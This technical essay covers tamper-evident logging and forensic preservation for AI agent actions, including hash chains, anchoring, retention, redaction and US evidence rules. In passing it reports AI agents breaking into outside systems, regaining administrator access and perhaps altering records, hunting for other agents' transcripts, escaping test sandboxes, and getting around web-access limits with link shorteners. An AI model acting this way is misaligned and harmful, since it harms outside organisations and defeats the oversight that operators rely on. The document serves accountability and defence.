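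This is an *inclusion proof*, and it needs only one more hash each time the log doubles. A tree of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256's 32-byte hashes. For a random entry in a chain of that length, the retailer would have to send about half a million hashes, or 17 MB. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype that returned a proof of about 3 KB from a log of 80 million events, where a chain might need 800 MB.

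A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown since an earlier check. Suppose the checker has the root of the first four entries and the log now has eight. The recorder sends the new root and *r*, the combined hash of entries five to eight. The checker computes

*H(old root ‖ r)*

If this equals the new root, nobody has changed the first four entries. When the old tree's size is not a power of two, the proof needs more hashes, but their number still grows only with the depth of the tree.

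Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, routinely uses both proofs. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same design to agents' actions.

The proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will check a root can rewrite the entries it covers without being detected. An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to a regulator and the other to a victim. Each version would pass its own checks, so the regulator and victim would have to compare roots to discover the difference.

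Crosby and Wallach also extend the tree so that each node records whether any entry below it has a particular flag. If the retailer flags every deletion, it can give investigators a list of deletions and prove that no flagged entry is missing, without handing over the rest of the log. The proof depends on the recorder flagging entries correctly. In their tests, one processor core handled 1,750 events a second, far more than most agents would need.

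### Anchoring with a witness

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust an operator that keeps the log, roots and keys in its own domain. To address this, the operator can anchor the log by regularly giving the latest root or chain hash to an outside witness. The hash reveals practically nothing about the log's contents, so the witness doesn't need permission to read them.

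The interval between anchors determines how much remains exposed. If agents take five actions a second, the recorder writes one entry for each, and it anchors every 60 seconds, then up to

*5 × 60 = 300*

recent entries can be rewritten unnoticed just before the next anchor. With separate entries for each call and result, the number is 600. Forward-secure keys protect most of these entries from an agent that breaks in during that minute, but not from an operator that holds the first key.

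For an important action, the recorder can anchor immediately. The retailer might do this before any deletion of more than a hundred rows, so that the authorisation gets an outside timestamp first.

| Witness | Who can check | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's log | Anyone to whom that company shows its copy | That the two companies aren't colluding |
| Timestamp authority | Anyone who accepts the authority's certificate | The authority's signing key and clock |
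| Transparency log | Anyone with the proof | The log's operator, unless others compare its roots |
| Public blockchain | Anyone with the entry and proof | That the blockchain stays available and doesn't reverse the record |

Schneier and Kelsey describe a simple version of the first arrangement, in which one machine sends its latest chain hash to another, which includes it in its own log. The retailer and its hosting provider could exchange hashes every minute, and neither could then rewrite its older entries without contradicting the other's records.

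A timestamp authority signs the hash together with the time. Both *NovaFabric* and Sharif's draft use RFC 3161, the standard protocol for this. A timestamp token from 19:08:00 shows that the deletion entry existed by then, but it doesn't show that the deletion happened at 19:07:41, because the recorder supplied that time.

Anchoring also helps after someone steals a signing key. If an intruder stole the retailer's key on November 5, a signature dated November 3 would prove little by itself, since the intruder could have backdated it. An outside timestamp from November 3 shows that the signed entry existed before the theft.

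The retailer still has to keep the log, because a witness with only a hash can't restore it. The witness should also raise an alarm if an anchor is late. Otherwise the operator could delay anchoring until it had edited the log.

### Write-once storage

Hashes make deletion detectable, but preventing it requires storage that nobody can overwrite. Schneier and Kelsey's examples are write-once disks and paper printouts. Cloud providers offer a software version, often called object lock, which blocks changes to a file, or its deletion, until a set date.

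Crosby and Wallach caution that write-once appliances are secure only if they work correctly. The same applies to a cloud service, so outsiders have to trust the provider and the retailer's settings. Some services let administrators with special permission remove a lock early, so a log kept as evidence should use a stricter setting.

The hashes in a full section of a Merkle tree never change, so the recorder can write them to write-once storage as each section fills. If an agent then wipes the recorder's machine, the stored copy survives, and investigators can use the anchored root to check whether it is the original. Neither the storage nor the root protects entries that were still waiting on the machine, so the delay before storage should be short.

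### *Agent Flight Recorder* and the case for a blockchain

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public blockchain. Each entry covers an action from the model's request to its effects, including any policy check, human approval and delegation. The recorder chains the entries and builds a tree from every 100. It then computes

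*Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)*

where *Mₜ* is the root of the latest tree and *Rₜ₋₁* is the result for the batch before. Only *Rₜ* and a link to the previous value go on the blockchain. A missing batch breaks the link to the next one.

The design leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because of privacy and providers' contracts. An operator that wants the reasoning as evidence would have to store it separately and add its hash to the log entry.

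Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder in 30 runs of 10,000 synthetic events each. The median event took 47.6 microseconds to record and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch and the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. A production system could send the transaction in the background. These delays are short compared with most tool calls, as is the 8.3 milliseconds that Nian and colleagues measured for a system that also checks actions before they run.

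They also altered a log at ten positions to see which layers would detect it:

| Alteration | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed only changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The tree caught those changes because the recorder had sealed the final batch. In a running system, the latest entries would still be exposed to undetected changes until the next seal. The perfect scores mainly show that the software implements the mathematics correctly, since the team chose the alterations and ran each test once.

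Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a system built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates use measured processing requirements but assumed prices. At those rates, the retailer's 1,440 anchors a day would cost about $3.30 on the layer-2 network or $9,900 on Ethereum. The number of events in a batch doesn't affect the cost of each anchor, because every anchor is the same size.

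Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain's advantage is that the parties to a dispute don't need to agree on a witness beforehand. This could matter when an agent harms a stranger, as at Hugging Face. But the stranger must know which blockchain account belongs to the operator. Otherwise the operator could anchor different versions of the log from several accounts and later reveal only the one that suits it. The stranger also needs the log entry and its proof, which the blockchain doesn't store.

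The team didn't test its system against a timestamp authority or any other ordinary witness. It accepts that write-once storage with a hash chain is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. For most operators, two unrelated timestamp authorities would probably provide nearly the same protection as a blockchain and be easier to maintain. A blockchain is worth considering if the operator expects disputes with parties who would reject any authority it chose.

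### What a valid log leaves open

None of these methods would have exposed the 28 false records in the test by Dai and colleagues, because the records were already false when they were written. Kelsey warned in the same 2006 email that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

The methods also can't show that every event was logged. If the scaffold never logs the call that ran `cleanup.py`, the log could be byte-for-byte identical to the log of a run in which the call never happened, with the same hashes, tags and anchors. No check of the log alone could then distinguish the two runs. Sequence numbers don't help, because the scaffold numbers only the entries it writes.

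*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore treats integrity and completeness as separate conditions, and proves under an explicit model that integrity checks alone can't support a claim of complete logging. It also considers "tamper-proof" a claim that no log can establish. The retailer could more accurately say that an outside party holds its hashes from a given date, and name the independent records it has compared the log with.

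Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. Outsiders could then check that the operator hadn't replaced the gateway with one that skips entries. The researchers haven't built this, and they acknowledge that a stolen hardware key or an action that avoids the gateway would still defeat the design.

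## Log volume, retention and privacy

An agent's log grows quickly because each call to the model repeats almost everything in the previous call. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that models keep nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send the whole conversation every time.

Suppose a run makes 200 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The inputs then come to

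*2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40.2 million tokens*

At four bytes a token, the full inputs take up about 161 MB, of which only 1.6 MB (400,000 tokens) is new text. Doubling the length of the run would double the new text but roughly quadruple the size of the full inputs.

| What the log stores | One run | 10,000 runs a day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input in full | 161 MB | 1.6 TB | 587 TB |
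| Each new piece once | 1.6 MB | 16 GB | 5.8 TB |

*Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of tracing at Alibaba, uses a storage price of $0.50 per gibibyte per month. At that rate, storing a year of full inputs would cost about $273,000 a month, compared with $2,700 for storing only the new pieces.

The example is longer than a typical run. In one collection that Park and colleagues analysed, real coding sessions averaged 87 steps and 140,000 tokens. A run that grew evenly to that size would take about 25 MB to log in full and 0.6 MB without the repeats. The example also assumes the log contains only text. Screenshots take more space and seldom repeat exactly, so removing repeats saves less for an agent that works in a browser.

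Some agent frameworks store repeated data. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) had agents read the same 2 KB file 200 times. LangGraph left 323 MB on disk and AutoGen left 102 MB, although the agents read only about 400 KB in total. Yu and colleagues also measured a production system, where the median task left 715 KB but a tenth of tasks left more than 81 MB. Operators should therefore plan storage around their longest runs.

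### Storing each piece once

Storing each message once and recording each input as a list of hashes removes the duplicate messages, but the lists still take up space. Listing every message for all 200 calls takes 20,100 hashes, or about 640 KB. Recording each input as "the previous input plus this message" takes only two hashes per call, or about 13 KB in total. An investigator can then rebuild an input by following the links back to the start.

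An edit to the history breaks this pattern. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) shows that when a scaffold shortens an early tool result, the provider has to process that turn and every later one as new text. The log's links would also no longer match what the scaffold sent. After a compaction or edit, the recorder should write one complete list of message hashes and continue from there. Most of those hashes will point to messages it has already stored.

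The recorder has to find repeated content before it formats the messages for storage. Yu and colleagues searched LangGraph's raw database files for repeated blocks and found almost none, even though the database held the same content about 12 times. The database had split long messages across pages, which hid the copies.

Yu and colleagues' deduplication program reduced the stored data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and all 310 files passed their restoration checks. They also used data saved by six frameworks to rebuild the exact conversation history behind 194 model calls. However, they took the boundaries between calls from a separate log, and only two of the six frameworks had saved the system prompt. A large store can therefore still lack part of the model's input. If the action log also contains a hash of each complete input, an investigator can check whether a rebuilt input is exact.

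With deduplication, losing one message from the store makes every input that contained it incomplete, so the operator needs a second copy of the store.

### What the other savings lose

| Method | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|
| Deduplication | Nothing, if every stored piece survives |
| Compression | Nothing, but searching takes longer |
| Sampling | The harmful run |
| Summaries | Exact wording, and details that seemed unimportant |
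| Full capture only after a warning | Everything before the warning, and harm that caused none |
| Cheaper storage for old logs | Time, while the operator retrieves them |

Ordinary compression can save more space than deduplication. It reduced LangGraph's data to about 0.04 MB a task, compared with 0.5 MB for Yu and colleagues' program, but nobody can read the archive without unpacking it. An operator can deduplicate recent logs, then compress them as they age.

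Sampling is much riskier. If the retailer kept a random 1% of its runs, it would have a 99% chance of keeping no record of the deletion. If it kept 10% and sampled the orchestrator's and sub-agent's runs independently, it would have a 1% chance of keeping both. A sampler should therefore either keep all the runs that share a trace identifier or discard them all.

Sampling runs after they finish helps, because the sampler can favour those with errors or unusual delays. But *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such samplers miss runs that look normal from outside despite containing a serious problem. The retailer's deletion was such a run, since the script finished in four seconds with no error.

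Alibaba used both kinds of sampling, and over 30 days about 27% of its analysts' searches for a trace failed because the sampler had discarded it. In one example from Huang and colleagues, analysts needed particular requests from four days earlier, which nobody could have known to keep. Their alternative, Mint, keeps the general pattern of every request and the details of only some, and needs 2.7% of the storage. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) similarly keeps the important parts of every trace. For an agent, though, the details are often the evidence, because a pattern such as "run a Python script, then delete rows" could describe hundreds of harmless runs.

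Sampling does have advantages for debugging. Yang and colleagues found that diagnostic tools located faults more accurately in their 1% sample than in the full data, because the sample contained less routine traffic. The retailer could therefore give its engineers a sample and keep the complete log as evidence, since it produces only 16 GB a day. Alibaba can't keep all its traces, because one of its systems produces about 20 pebibytes of them a day.

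If an operator must sample, it should still keep the following for every run:

- the start and end, with the parent run, model version, credential and responsible person
- model outputs
- tool calls as requested and as executed, with their outcomes
- approvals, refusals and errors
- compactions and memory writes
- credentials the agent could see, and outside addresses it contacted
- gaps, restarts and changes of settings in the recorder itself

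A logging system can more safely shorten progress messages and routine health checks. It can also more safely shorten documents if another system keeps every version and the log records the version number and a hash.

A summary can help an investigator find the right run but can't replace the record. Keeping only the tool output that the agent used can discard evidence investigators need. Park and colleagues found that agents never referred again to 36% of tool outputs. In the retailer's run, these would include the database comment from step 6, which warned that some real customers had no orders. Investigators need to explain, among other things, why the agent didn't use that comment.

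Recording in full only after a warning has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. Such an alert is a good reason to keep a run's log for longer, but it comes too late to start recording. An alarm on the retailer's deletion would have gone off 29 steps after the agent opened the wiki page. To preserve those earlier steps, the recorder would have to hold everything until the run ended, and the runs in the four incidents that Anthropic assessed lasted between 10 and 34 hours. There may also be no alarm at all, as Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

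### How long to keep the logs

An operator can't investigate an incident if it deletes the logs before anyone notices the harm. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. It assigns incident investigation to the operational logs, but the incidents at Anthropic suggest that 90 days is too short.

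Anthropic began looking for such incidents on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents by July 24. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time of its report, and neither had detected the intrusion.

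The first scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. A 90-day retention limit would have deleted the record of that incident by early May.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from non-cyber evaluations, training environments and sub-agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

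Anthropic had already found all four incidents before this search of 481 million transcripts, which mainly provided evidence that there were no more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly presents the search as necessary to find them, but it is probably right that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale.

Investigators also go back to old logs with new questions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. A company that had kept only the runs it considered dangerous at the time might have had no record of these cases.

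An operator can estimate how much evidence a retention period would lose. Suppose half of the retailer's incidents surface within 60 days, and half of the remainder in each further 60 days. The share that surfaces after *T* days is

*2^(−T/60)*

That is 35% after 90 days, 12.5% after 180 and about 1.5% after a year. The retailer's history may make the delays look shorter than they are, because it doesn't include incidents nobody has discovered yet.

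A year is a reasonable minimum for keeping full records, unless the law requires longer. The basic record of each action can stay for several years because it is small. At 512 bytes an entry, the size that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, 10,000 runs a day with 200 calls each produce about 1 GB of records daily. The retention period should start when the run's effects end, which may be long after the run itself. If an agent saves a note that other agents rely on for eight months, investigators may need the record of who wrote it for a year after that.

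### An index, and a list of every log

Anthropic had the January transcript all along, but it had no reliable way to list every run that had reached the internet. An index of what each run touched would have provided that list, and it would also have helped in the July inquiry.

The index has to reflect observed connections rather than intended settings, so its connection field should come from network records. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew the machines were connected, so a field copied from the configuration would have marked the harmful runs as offline. The operator should keep the index for at least as long as the basic action records.

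An index covers only the logs connected to it, so the operator also needs an inventory of every place that holds logs. For each place, the inventory should list the owner, the period covered, the format, the deletion date and who can grant access. It should include copies held by model providers, contractors and evaluation partners, and separate stores for sub-agents.

The operator can check the inventory by counting runs. If the system that starts the retailer's agents launched 10,000 runs on a given day and the listed stores contain 9,940, then 60 runs are missing or in an unlisted store. Comparing the counts daily would reveal the gap while the people who set up an unlisted store still remember where it is.

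### What a complete log exposes

Deduplication makes storage cheap, so the main argument against keeping everything is the harm the log itself could do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning, retrieved personal data and details from access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. Someone who stole the retailer's log could get customer records, internal documents and a guide to the company's systems in one place. Agents may also seek out logs, as some of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for other agents' transcripts.

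Passwords and other secrets often enter logs by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 add-on skills for agents and found security problems in 520. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the patterns it found, because agent frameworks pass the model whatever a program prints. That output then enters the transcript and every later input. In a 200-call run, a password printed in the result of call 40 would appear in 160 stored inputs. Deduplicating the inputs would leave a single copy to find and remove.

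*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes a credential vault, which also keeps secrets out of the log. If a secret ends up in the log anyway, the operator should replace it immediately, since write-once storage may prevent the entry from being deleted.

### Redaction

AWS recommends removing personal data before the log reaches storage, and calls this "the only reliable place to do it". Redaction at write time protects against theft, misuse and careless access because the log never contains the data, but it is irreversible. If the retailer's recorder had removed every customer's name and number, investigators couldn't have used the log to identify the 4,312 deleted accounts. A filter that removes too much might also delete the sentence that caused the incident.

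Secrets and personal data therefore need different treatment. Investigators almost never need the password itself, only a way to recognise it elsewhere. The recorder can replace each secret with a label computed by HMAC, such as `[secret:4be1]`. If the same label appears in the settings file and the debugging file, investigators can tell that the storage token leaked, without having the token. They may need personal data as evidence, so encrypting it is usually better than removing it.

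The recorder should log each redaction's position, the type of data removed and the version of the rule applied. If it also keeps a plain hash of the original message, someone could recover a removed phone number by trying possible numbers until the hash matches. Adding a long random value, called a *salt*, to the message before hashing prevents this, as long as the salt isn't stored with the redacted text.

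*Mandato* (2026), a system that enforces signed permissions for agents, replaces sensitive values in its log with hashes that the operator can later match to the originals. A customer who receives the salt can prove that a record refers to them by supplying the value. The hash can't be used to recover a value that nobody has kept.

### Encryption and erasure

Encryption keeps the evidence while limiting who can read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the content of each event apart from its basic record and encrypt it under its own key. They derive the keys in two steps, using a standard function called HKDF:

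*batch key = HKDF(master key, batch number)*

*event key = HKDF(batch key, event identifier)*

The operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can't derive the other keys from them. The auditor decrypts each of the three events and checks it against the hash in the log, so encryption doesn't weaken the proof that the content is original. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who obtains the batch key, for example through a subpoena, can read the entire batch.

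Encrypted text is hard to search. If Anthropic had encrypted its transcripts under separate keys, its first-stage search would have required decrypting all 481 million. The recorder should therefore extract the fields for the index before it encrypts the content. It can also replace customer numbers in the index with HMAC labels, which let an authorised investigator search for a known customer without exposing a list of all customers.

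Encryption also lets the operator erase content from storage that nobody can overwrite, because destroying the key makes the content unreadable. Similarly, *aiAuthZ* clears an entry's encrypted content but keeps the entry itself, so the hash chain stays intact.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that deleting an event key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event key again. By their formula, the same is true of a batch key while the master key exists. Destroying the batch key or the master key also erases unrelated events. A separate random key for each customer is simpler for data that a customer may ask to have erased. To erase that data, the operator must destroy the key, every backup of it, and any copies of the data in other logs. Yu and colleagues warn that deduplication complicates this, since several runs may share one stored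 message. They recommend keeping a separate store for each customer of a service and counting the references to each message, so that the store deletes the message when its last reference is removed.

After erasure, investigators can still establish that an action took place, when it happened and which tool the agent used, but they can no longer read the action's content. The operator should log each erasure with its date and the rule that required it, so that nobody mistakes it for a cover-up. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining records still point to a person.

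Restricting access preserves the most evidence because it leaves the record unchanged. If the retailer stored message content separately from ordinary traces, as OpenTelemetry recommends, its engineers could see times, tools and outcomes without seeing customers' data. Reading that data would require an incident number and a second person's approval. The content store should log every read to help the retailer show later who handled the evidence. At least two people should be able to grant access at any hour; otherwise, investigators may have to wait overnight for it.

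## Preserving logs and meeting evidentiary standards

After an incident, an operator can lose evidence through its own routines, such as deleting old log entries, resetting sandboxes, or rebuilding a machine that holds the only copy of a file. Two general guides explain how to prevent this. RFC 3227 (IETF, 2002) describes how to collect and archive evidence from computers, and ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) covers identifying, collecting, copying and preserving digital evidence. Both predate AI agents, but most of their advice still applies.

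### The first hours

Suppose that at 10:00 UTC on November 6, a customer's complaint alerts the retailer to the deletion. The program that repeats the deletion every hour is still running and will next delete customer records at 10:07.

One responder suspends all processes that automatically delete records. These include ordinary log clean-up, sandbox resets, the removal of unused messages from a deduplicated store, and the scheduled destruction of encryption keys, which is easy to forget.

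Meanwhile, another responder freezes the agent and its programs. On Linux, a stop signal suspends a process and leaves its memory intact, so the retailer can prevent the 10:07 deletion and copy the memory afterwards. Killing the program would also prevent the deletion, but would discard the memory and any credentials or addresses in it.

Nobody should ask the agent to explain itself in the original run, because the exchange would become part of the transcript, might lead the agent to call more tools, and, if long, could trigger a compaction. Investigators can question a copy later.

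The responders then copy the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. RFC 3227 calls this the order of volatility. Its list runs from the processor and memory through temporary files, disks, and remote logs to backups. That order suits a single machine whose disk outlasts its memory. In a cloud system, a disk may vanish at the next reset and a provider may delete its copy on a schedule the retailer doesn't control, so responders should sort the sources by when each will be deleted.

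| Source | When it may disappear | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and network connections of the hourly program | When someone ends it or restarts the machine | Freeze the program, then copy its memory |
| Sandbox files | At the next reset | Take a snapshot of the disk |
| Scaffold's runtime log | Within a day in some scaffolds | Stop the clean-up routine and copy what remains |
| Model provider's copy of the requests and reasoning | When the provider's retention period ends | Send a preservation request the same day |
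| Database audit log and wiki history | After weeks or months | Copy and hash |
| Action log in write-once storage | After years | Copy last, and note the latest anchored hash |

RFC 3227 also advises against trusting the programs on an affected machine, because an intruder may have replaced them. If the agent could have gained full control of its machine, responders should take the snapshots from the layer beneath it.

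As they make each copy, they hash it and open a custody record:

```
item: EV-014   transcript of run b03d
source: log store, scaffold stream   period: 2026-11-03
copied: 2026-11-06T10:41:07Z   by: u-0533   tool: log-export 2.3
source_hash: sha256:91be...   copy_hash: sha256:91be...
stored: evidence store, write-once
transfer: 2026-11-07T09:30:00Z   from: u-0533   to: outside examiner
reason: analysis   hash_on_receipt: sha256:91be...
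```

The examiner works on another copy, and the same details are recorded for each later transfer. Under ISO/IEC 27037, another competent person should be able to audit the process and get the same result by repeating it. Nobody can repeat a copy of a running program's memory, because the memory keeps changing, so responders should record why they made the copy and what their tools may have altered.

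Preservation requests to the model provider, the storage provider and any contractors should list request identifiers, accounts and an exact UTC period, because a provider can't search for "all relevant logs". Without a contract or a court order, a private company's request usually isn't binding. While seeking a court order, US law enforcement can require communications and cloud providers to hold existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request. A victim whose evidence is held by an uncooperative provider therefore has a reason to contact the police early.

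### When containment threatens the evidence

Stopping an agent and preserving evidence can require opposite actions, as OpenAI found twice in July 2026. On July 5, it took the compromised Artifactory server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The agents could no longer change the storage, but they might have altered records while they had administrator access.

The second response was harder, because agents had regained administrator access on July 19 and were still active. In the first hours of July 20, responders ended six pods (groups of containers) that the models had created, and they disabled 311 repositories that carried the message board. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. These steps were necessary to remove the agents, but any of them could have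 destroyed records.

OpenAI copied the message board only that day, too late for Wijk and colleagues to rule out that agents had altered it. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the board's importance. Operators should therefore take regular snapshots of any shared server that agents can write to, so that preservation doesn't depend on someone recognising what matters.

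OpenAI handled the agents' files on Organization 1's platform more carefully, preserving them before removing them from public view. Deleting them immediately would have stopped the leak sooner, but might have destroyed the credentials that connected the two companies' investigations.

Responders can often contain an incident and still preserve the evidence by cutting the network connection, freezing the machine, taking a snapshot from the layer below, and only then ending processes and rebuilding. If the harm is serious and a snapshot would take too long, containment should come first. The custody record should then list what evidence the responders gave up and who made the decision.

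### What the keeper of a log must prove in US courts

A log offered in a US federal court has to satisfy several rules, each of which concerns a different fact about it.

| Rule | What the keeper must show | What the retailer could use |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Rule 901(b)(9) | The system that made the record produces accurate results | A description of each recorder, clock checks, and comparisons between recorders |
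| Evidence Rule 902(13) | The same, through a qualified person's certificate instead of live testimony | A certificate from an engineer who maintains the recorder |
| Evidence Rule 902(14) | A copy matches the original, normally because their hashes agree | The custody record |
| Evidence Rule 803(6) | Someone with knowledge made the record at about the time, as a regular practice of the business | The logging policy, and approval entries written as managers made their decisions |
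| Civil Rule 37(e) | If data is missing, the keeper took reasonable steps to preserve it | The time at which each deletion routine stopped, and the preservation requests |

Authentication is usually the easiest evidentiary requirement to meet. The party offering the log needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the log is what the party claims it is. A certificate under Rule 902(13) or 902(14) can save the cost of bringing an engineer to court if the other side gets written notice and a chance to inspect the record and certificate.

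An authentic record can still be wrong. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that a certificate for computer output "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". Whoever signs the certificate therefore has to know the recorder's faults. For example, an engineer who certified SWE-agent's transcripts as accurate would have been wrong about the runs in which the scaffold dropped the model's replies without recording that it had done so.

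Rule 901(b)(9) may change. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes an October 2025 memo in which the committee's reporter discussed the criticism that the rule confuses authentication with reliability. The reporter also warned that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate. A log keeper who can prove both authenticity and reliability is prepared whether or not the rule changes.

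Rule 37(e) applies to electronic data that a party should have kept because it expected litigation. The retailer probably has a duty to keep the runtime log from the morning of November 6 at the latest. If its clean-up routine deletes the log on November 7 and no other source can replace it, a judge can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest sanctions, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable or deciding the case against the retailer, only after finding that the retailer intended to deprive the other side of the data.

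Preservation duties can also override a company's ordinary privacy practices. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new logs lasted until September. An operator therefore needs a way to suspend deletion for particular runs or customers, or it may have to stop all deletion.

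### Whether an agent's statements are hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The federal definition covers only statements by persons.

An action log combines human statements with machine records, so a single entry can be partly hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that a map pin wasn't hearsay if Google Earth had placed and labelled it automatically, but would have been if a person had typed the label. By the same reasoning, the exit code of `cleanup.py` isn't hearsay, but a manager's typed comment that "these accounts are all fake" would be if the retailer offered it to prove they were fake. The comment might still be admissible under Rule 803(6) as a routine business record.

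Whether the hearsay rule applies also depends on why a statement is offered. If the retailer offers the wiki sentence "test accounts have no orders" only to show what the agent had read, the rule doesn't apply, because the retailer isn't relying on the sentence being true.

The agent's reasoning, explanations and "confessions" currently fall outside the hearsay rule because no person made them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considers hearsay a poor fit for AI output, since a party can't cross-examine an AI process. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents law professor Jeffrey Bellin's opposing proposal, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. He points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

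Under Bellin's proposal, the timing of an agent's statement could affect whether a court admits it, because the exceptions generally favour routine records made at the time over explanations given later in answer to a question. The statement of purpose that a scaffold requires with every consequential tool call might therefore be easier to admit than a confession like the one in the PocketOS case. If a victim offered the confession against the company that ran the agent, the dispute could move to another exception, which admits statements by a party's "agent or employee". A court would then have to decide whether software can be an agent in that sense.

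Bellin is right that there is a gap, but calling a statement hearsay wouldn't show whether it was true. The committee's objection is also less decisive for agents than for some other AI systems, because investigators can ask copies of the same model the question in different ways, as Anthropic did, and show the court how much the answers vary. This is only a partial substitute for cross-examination, and it is impossible if the developer has deleted the model.

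Courts have treated machine evidence inconsistently, as hearsay, as physical evidence or as the method behind an expert's opinion (Roth, *Machine Testimony*). *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (Welton, 2024) reports that in criminal trials, courts almost always hold that defendants have no constitutional right to confront machine-generated evidence unless it also contains testimonial statements by a human operator. Defendants who can't confront such evidence depend more on access to the underlying log.

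### Proposed Rule 707 and claims of fabrication

The committee published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The evidence would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony, such as sufficient data and sound methods.

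The comments were mixed, and many people considered "machine-generated" too broad. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It prepared a new draft that covers only AI, ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system works, and requires advance notice to the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

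The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether a rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin's abstract treats the proposal as having failed, but the committee's own report describes it as under study. Rule 707 is not in force, so an investigator can't rely on it to admit or exclude evidence.

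Even if the committee adopts the rule, it would probably not cover most entries in an action log, because a record that `cleanup.py` started at 19:07:41 isn't an expert opinion. It could cover an AI model's analysis of the log. In the July 2026 inquiry, for example, an AI model classified the motives of 100 agents, a task that a human expert might otherwise have done.

The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges consider which records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. It also recommends checking whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators have access to it. Investigators who use AI should therefore log their own analysis as carefully as they document the incident.

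The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for fabricated evidence. The debate is mainly about fake video and audio, but the draft also covers text, so someone could use it to claim that an operator generated a transcript after the incident. The challenger would first need evidence from which a reasonable person could find fabrication. The operator would then have to show that the transcript was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. An outside timestamp from November 3 would help the retailer answer a claim that it invented the transcript on November 6.

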